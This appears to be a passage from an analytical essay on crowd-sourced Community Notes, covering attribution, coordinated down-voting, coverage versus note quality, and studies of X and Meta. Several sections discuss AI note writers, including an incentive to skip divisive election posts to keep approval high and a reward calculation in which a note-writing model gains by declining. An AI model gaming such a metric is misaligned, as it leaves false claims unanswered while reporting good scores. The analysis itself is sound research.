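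Attribution can partly avoid this problem, as a second rumour shows. In October 2026, posts claimed that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, had been in a mental health facility. In *Talarico's Campaign-Trail Absence Sparks False Rumor*, Gore (2026) reported that the Ohio centre named in the rumour denied he had been a patient, and that Talarico said he had spent several days at home in Texas with the flu. An AI note writer that DiResta had built for election rumours submitted a note on this claim. She approves its drafts before they go to raters. It is unclear whether the note reached Helpful status, so it cannot count as a success or a failure for factual notes.

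The facts of the Talarico case are easy to attribute. Someone who distrusts both Talarico and the centre could still accept that the centre issued a denial. "The centre says he was never a patient" is also much more informative than "this claim is unconfirmed". But a suspicious reader can accept that the centre denied the rumour and still believe it, so this kind of agreement may change few minds.

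Organised voting is another problem. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note refuting an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, which reached Helpful status after about three hours. The account that posted the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and the note lost its status within about a day. Voting on each statement separately could make such a campaign easier, because its organisers would need to defeat only the decisive statement.

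Platforms could avoid these vetoes by following Wikipedia and using sources to determine what is contested. Twitter's labeling in 2020 was similar, with staff checking a claim about a suspicious batch of ballots against the official record. But many people dismissed the fact-checkers behind such labels as biased, and DiResta supports Community Notes partly because crowd corrections may reach people who distrust institutions. Raters also catch errors. The Columbia Journalism Review found that raters declined to publish an AI note that placed a September 2025 incident "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021".

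A compromise would be to check facts against public records and ask opposing groups only whether the selection of facts is fair and relevant. Raters could then object to a missing fact, but not vote down an official count. This depends on the record being available in time, which it often isn't during an election. DiResta found that many state and local government websites block automated tools, so her note writer often had to wait until a journalist or fact-checker had published the same information. Officials may also be too busy running the election to explain a suspicious video, and some rumours turn out to be true.

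Asking about every statement would also take more of raters' time. A note with five statements needs five judgements from each rater, and *X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd* (DiResta, 2026) reports that 88% of notes already sit at "needs more ratings". The shortage of published notes is severe on election claims, as *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports. A platform could save effort by splitting only the notes that, as in Los Angeles, have plenty of ratings but no agreement. Separate votes on those notes would reveal most about whether people reject the facts or only the conclusion.

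## What stricter requirements do to coverage

Every informativeness requirement gives a platform another reason to withhold a note. Coverage, the share of posts needing a note that receive one, can therefore fall even as the published notes improve. Quality measures usually don't capture this drop because they include only published notes. For example, a platform that displays one excellent note and leaves 99 other false posts without notes would get a perfect quality score with 1% coverage.

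### The incentive to choose easy posts

Agreement is far easier to reach on some subjects than on others. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) analysed the 1.9 million notes written on X up to March 2025 and found that 39% of notes reporting scams, fraud and impersonation reached Helpful status, compared with 6.9% of notes about the 2024 US presidential election.

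Suppose 100 posts about scams and 100 about an election all need a note. Two writers succeed at roughly these rates, but one writes notes on all 200 posts while the other writes only on the scam posts.

| | Notes written | Helpful notes | Approval rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes on both subjects | 200 | 46 | 23% | 23% |
| Writes only on scams | 100 | 39 | 39% | 19.5% |

The second writer has a much higher approval rate but leaves more posts without a note. Judging writers by approval, as X does when it ties AI writers' quotas to their hit rate, gives them a reason to avoid writing about the election.

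### How two pass rates combine

Suppose 100 posts need a note and each gets one proposal. Half of the notes are specific, and 40 of the 100 would win approval from both sides. Multiplying 50% by 40% suggests that 20 posts will get a note that is both specific and widely approved. But this is right only if specific and vague notes are equally likely to win approval. The overall rates are the same in every row of this table:

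| | Specific notes approved (of 50) | Vague notes approved (of 50) | Posts with a specific, approved note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity makes no difference | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| Specific notes are more divisive | 12 | 28 | 12% |
| Raters mark down vague notes | 30 | 10 | 30% |

Coverage under a requirement for specific notes equals the share of notes that are specific multiplied by the approval rate among them. In the second row, half the notes are specific and 12 of those 50 are approved, a rate of 24%, so the requirement would cut coverage from 40% to 12%. If writers responded by adding detail to every vague note, and the new versions were approved at the same rate as the existing specific ones, coverage would still reach only 24%.

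Having several notes on each post may help less than one would expect. If each specific note had an independent 24% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 56% of the time. But the same division among raters can keep all three from passing, as it did with the dozens of notes on the Los Angeles ballot count.

The most realistic row probably depends on the subject. Solovev and Pröllochs found that raters prefer notes with links, which fits the third row, but they measured helpful votes rather than agreement between groups. The approval rate among specific notes on each subject would show which row applies, but nobody appears to have published it.

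### Notes that the agreement rule keeps hidden

Most of the evidence on coverage comes from X and concerns the agreement rule. No platform appears to have published coverage figures from before and after it added an informativeness requirement.

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found that the share of notes reaching Helpful status has broadly declined since May 2024. Its latest version covers all 2.75 million notes written up to 1 June 2026. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025.

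Nobody has established what caused the decline. The source rule is not an obvious candidate, since X introduced it seven months before the decline began. Coverage also differs from the share of notes that succeed. If contributors propose ten notes on a post and X displays one, the post is covered even though nine notes failed.

A low publication rate could reduce coverage later by discouraging writers. To test this, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared first-time writers whose notes scored just above and just below the publication threshold. Publication appeared to raise the chance of writing a second note by 9.6 percentage points, from about 69%. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −3.3 to +23.5 points, so publication may have no effect or a large one.

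Divisive subjects do worse than others under the agreement rule. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used keywords to find notes about four elections and compared them with all notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes reaching Helpful status | All notes reaching Helpful status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
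| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that, among posts with proposed notes, about 3% of Elon Musk's and fewer than 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign received a note rated Helpful. They did not judge whether the hidden notes were accurate, so some may have been rightly hidden. They describe the amount of polarising content left without a note as a design choice by X, because it depends on the approval threshold and the penalties in the scoring model.

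In a simulation, researchers can tell good notes from bad ones because they decide in advance which notes are helpful. Truong and colleagues gave every simulated note a true helpfulness score and a true viewpoint number, generated ratings from these, and ran X's open-source code on the ratings. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, with the ratings distributed among notes much as they are on X.

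When raters were polarised or mainly rated notes from their own side, the code left more than 40% of the truly helpful notes unpublished. When raters varied widely in leniency, it left more than 80% unpublished. It missed only 1.3% in an initial check on a smaller dataset of 2,000 notes and 2,000 raters, where there was no polarisation and every rater rated every note.

Polarisation can't explain the whole gap, because Truong and colleagues put the figure at 30–40% for the larger datasets even without it. Missing ratings probably explain much of the rest, since the scoring penalty lowers the intercepts of notes with few ratings. If so, the 1.3% shows what the code can do under ideal conditions and is a poor guide to its performance on X.

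Hostile raters could lower coverage further. In the simulations, a coordinated group making up 5–20% of raters could block nearly all the helpful notes it targeted.

All of these percentages depend on assumptions about how people rate. Truong and colleagues also used code from June 2025, before X added the Gaussian scorer. The simulations don't measure informativeness, because simulated notes have no text. A simulated note counts as helpful if its true scores meet X's usual limits.

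In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later lost Helpful status and disappeared. X had displayed only 10% of proposed notes, so about 7% of all proposed notes were displayed and stayed up. Notes on health and political posts were more likely to disappear.

Chuai and colleagues also found that once a note was public, people whose past ratings resembled its author's became more supportive, while people with opposing records became more negative. The negative ratings appear to have caused a substantial part of the losses of public status. Some of these notes may have deserved to lose it, since later raters can catch errors that earlier ones missed. X also now delays notes that seem likely to lose their status, so the current rate of loss may be lower.

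Agreement scoring can affect coverage even when a platform uses it to rank links. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, studied 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple version of agreement-based ranking improved the quality of the websites at the top but could push down links on controversial topics. For example, a careful article about abortion could rank below an article about gardening because readers disagree more about abortion. Ranking by agreement can have this effect even without an informativeness requirement.

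### False posts without a note

Studies that start from false posts come closer to measuring coverage. In October 2026, NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites' reliability, reported that X had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the midterm elections. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), only 13 of the posts carried a note, which implies a sample of about 188.

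The percentage refers to posts, and many posts can repeat the same claim. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that posts spreading 23 of 27 false claims went unflagged. The other four claims, or 15%, apparently had a note on at least one post.

These figures show low coverage under X's whole system, but they don't isolate the effect of the agreement rule or of any informativeness requirement. The notes may have been missing because contributors didn't write any, or because raters rejected them, ignored them or split along party lines.

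In an earlier study, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that tracks online speech, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US elections. Fortune (2024) reported that 209 of them (74%) had accurate notes that X did not display. These notes had failed to get through the rating process, so more writers would not have solved the problem.

### Hard claims and unnecessary notes

There is much less evidence about informativeness. In the most relevant study, *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) tested whether notes succeed less often when a claim takes more work to check. They collected 2,250 posts about vaccines on which contributors had proposed notes, and asked 382 Americans to judge how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check.

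Posts that participants judged easiest to check received a Helpful note 9.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the hardest. Contributors proposed just as many notes on the hard claims, but those notes got fewer ratings. The drop was significant for helpful ratings but not for unhelpful ones, so raters seem to have skipped these notes rather than rated them unhelpful.

The raters who took part were slightly more likely to tick "missing key points" on notes about harder claims. The tag's share of ratings rose by about 0.7 percentage points for each step on a five-point difficulty scale. A veto or higher threshold based on this tag would therefore reject notes more often on hard claims, which participants also found more believable. The effect is small, though, and participants agreed only weakly about which claims were difficult. Vaccines may also differ from other subjects.

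Counting every published note can make coverage look better than it is. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the midterms. An AI model classified 1,669 of them as political, and Mantzarlis agreed with 90% of its classifications in a sample. Some of the political notes corrected politicians' false claims, but many offered unnecessary context or opinion rather than fact checks.

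These notes had all passed Meta's agreement test, and Meta also requires a supporting link, so the two requirements together did not ensure that a note corrected anything. A stricter requirement would have reduced the number of notes, but it might not have left many more false claims unanswered, because notes that only gave an opinion had not corrected the posts anyway. Nobody outside Meta can measure coverage properly, since the company publishes only the notes that pass.

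### Ways to protect coverage

Milli and colleagues suggest taking the topic into account when ranking by agreement, so that an article about abortion competes with other articles about abortion instead of with articles about gardening. This makes sense for a feed, where space is limited, but notes on different posts do not compete for space.

In the earlier example, 39 of 100 scam notes and 7 of 100 election notes became Helpful. Publishing the best 23 on each subject would keep the total at 46, but it would replace 16 well-supported scam notes with 16 election notes that have less support. Lowering the threshold for election notes would add the same 16 without dropping any scam notes.

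The drawback of lowering the agreement threshold is that the additional notes would have weaker support across groups, on a subject where a biased note could do serious harm. A platform could apply the lower threshold only to notes that meet a strict informativeness requirement, such as citing an official record for the disputed figure. The requirement would then increase coverage by allowing some notes to appear with less agreement.

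The platform could instead apply the requirement only when choosing among notes that have already passed the agreement test. It would show the most specific one, and a post with a single vague note would keep it. In the calculation with 100 posts, coverage would stay at 40%. Some vague notes, such as a bare verdict with a link to a fact-check, are better than no note, but the vague crime note is worse than none because it can make a false claim look debatable.

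When notes fail because they have too few ratings, a platform could seek more raters before changing any threshold. For instance, it could send neglected notes on difficult claims to people on both sides. In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, the code missed fewer helpful notes when raters tended to rate notes from the opposing side. More ratings would do little for notes on which raters are already deadlocked.

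Platforms also need to count unanswered posts when they evaluate writers, which means deciding which posts needed a note. They could start with user requests. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that people had requested notes on 1.91 million posts by March 2025, and that 17.1% of the posts with at least five requests eventually received a Helpful note. But people can request notes on accurate posts they dislike, and an organised group could inflate the number of requests. Having professional fact-checkers review a random sample of widely seen posts would cost more but be harder to manipulate.

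The count should include posts that authors later delete. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that authors deleted 33.4% of posts with Helpful notes, compared with 15.1% of posts whose notes had not reached that status. If 20 of 100 posts received a Helpful note and authors deleted posts at these rates, a researcher who sampled only the surviving posts would estimate coverage at about 16% instead of 20%.

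Coverage also needs to be measured separately for each subject, or a writer could make up for unanswered election claims with more notes on scams. A post should count as answered only if its note is informative, since a writer could otherwise raise the total easily with vague notes.

A model trained to write notes needs a similar correction if it can decline to write one. Suppose a Helpful note earns 1, a Not Helpful note loses 1, and an undecided note or no note earns 0. A note with a 7% chance of becoming Helpful and a 10% chance of becoming Not Helpful has an expected reward of −0.03, so the model does better by declining. A penalty of 0.05 for declining on a post that needs a note would make writing the better choice. A penalty of 0.50 would be too high, because the model would then do better by submitting even a note with a 10% chance of becoming Helpful and a 50% chance of becoming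 Not Helpful.
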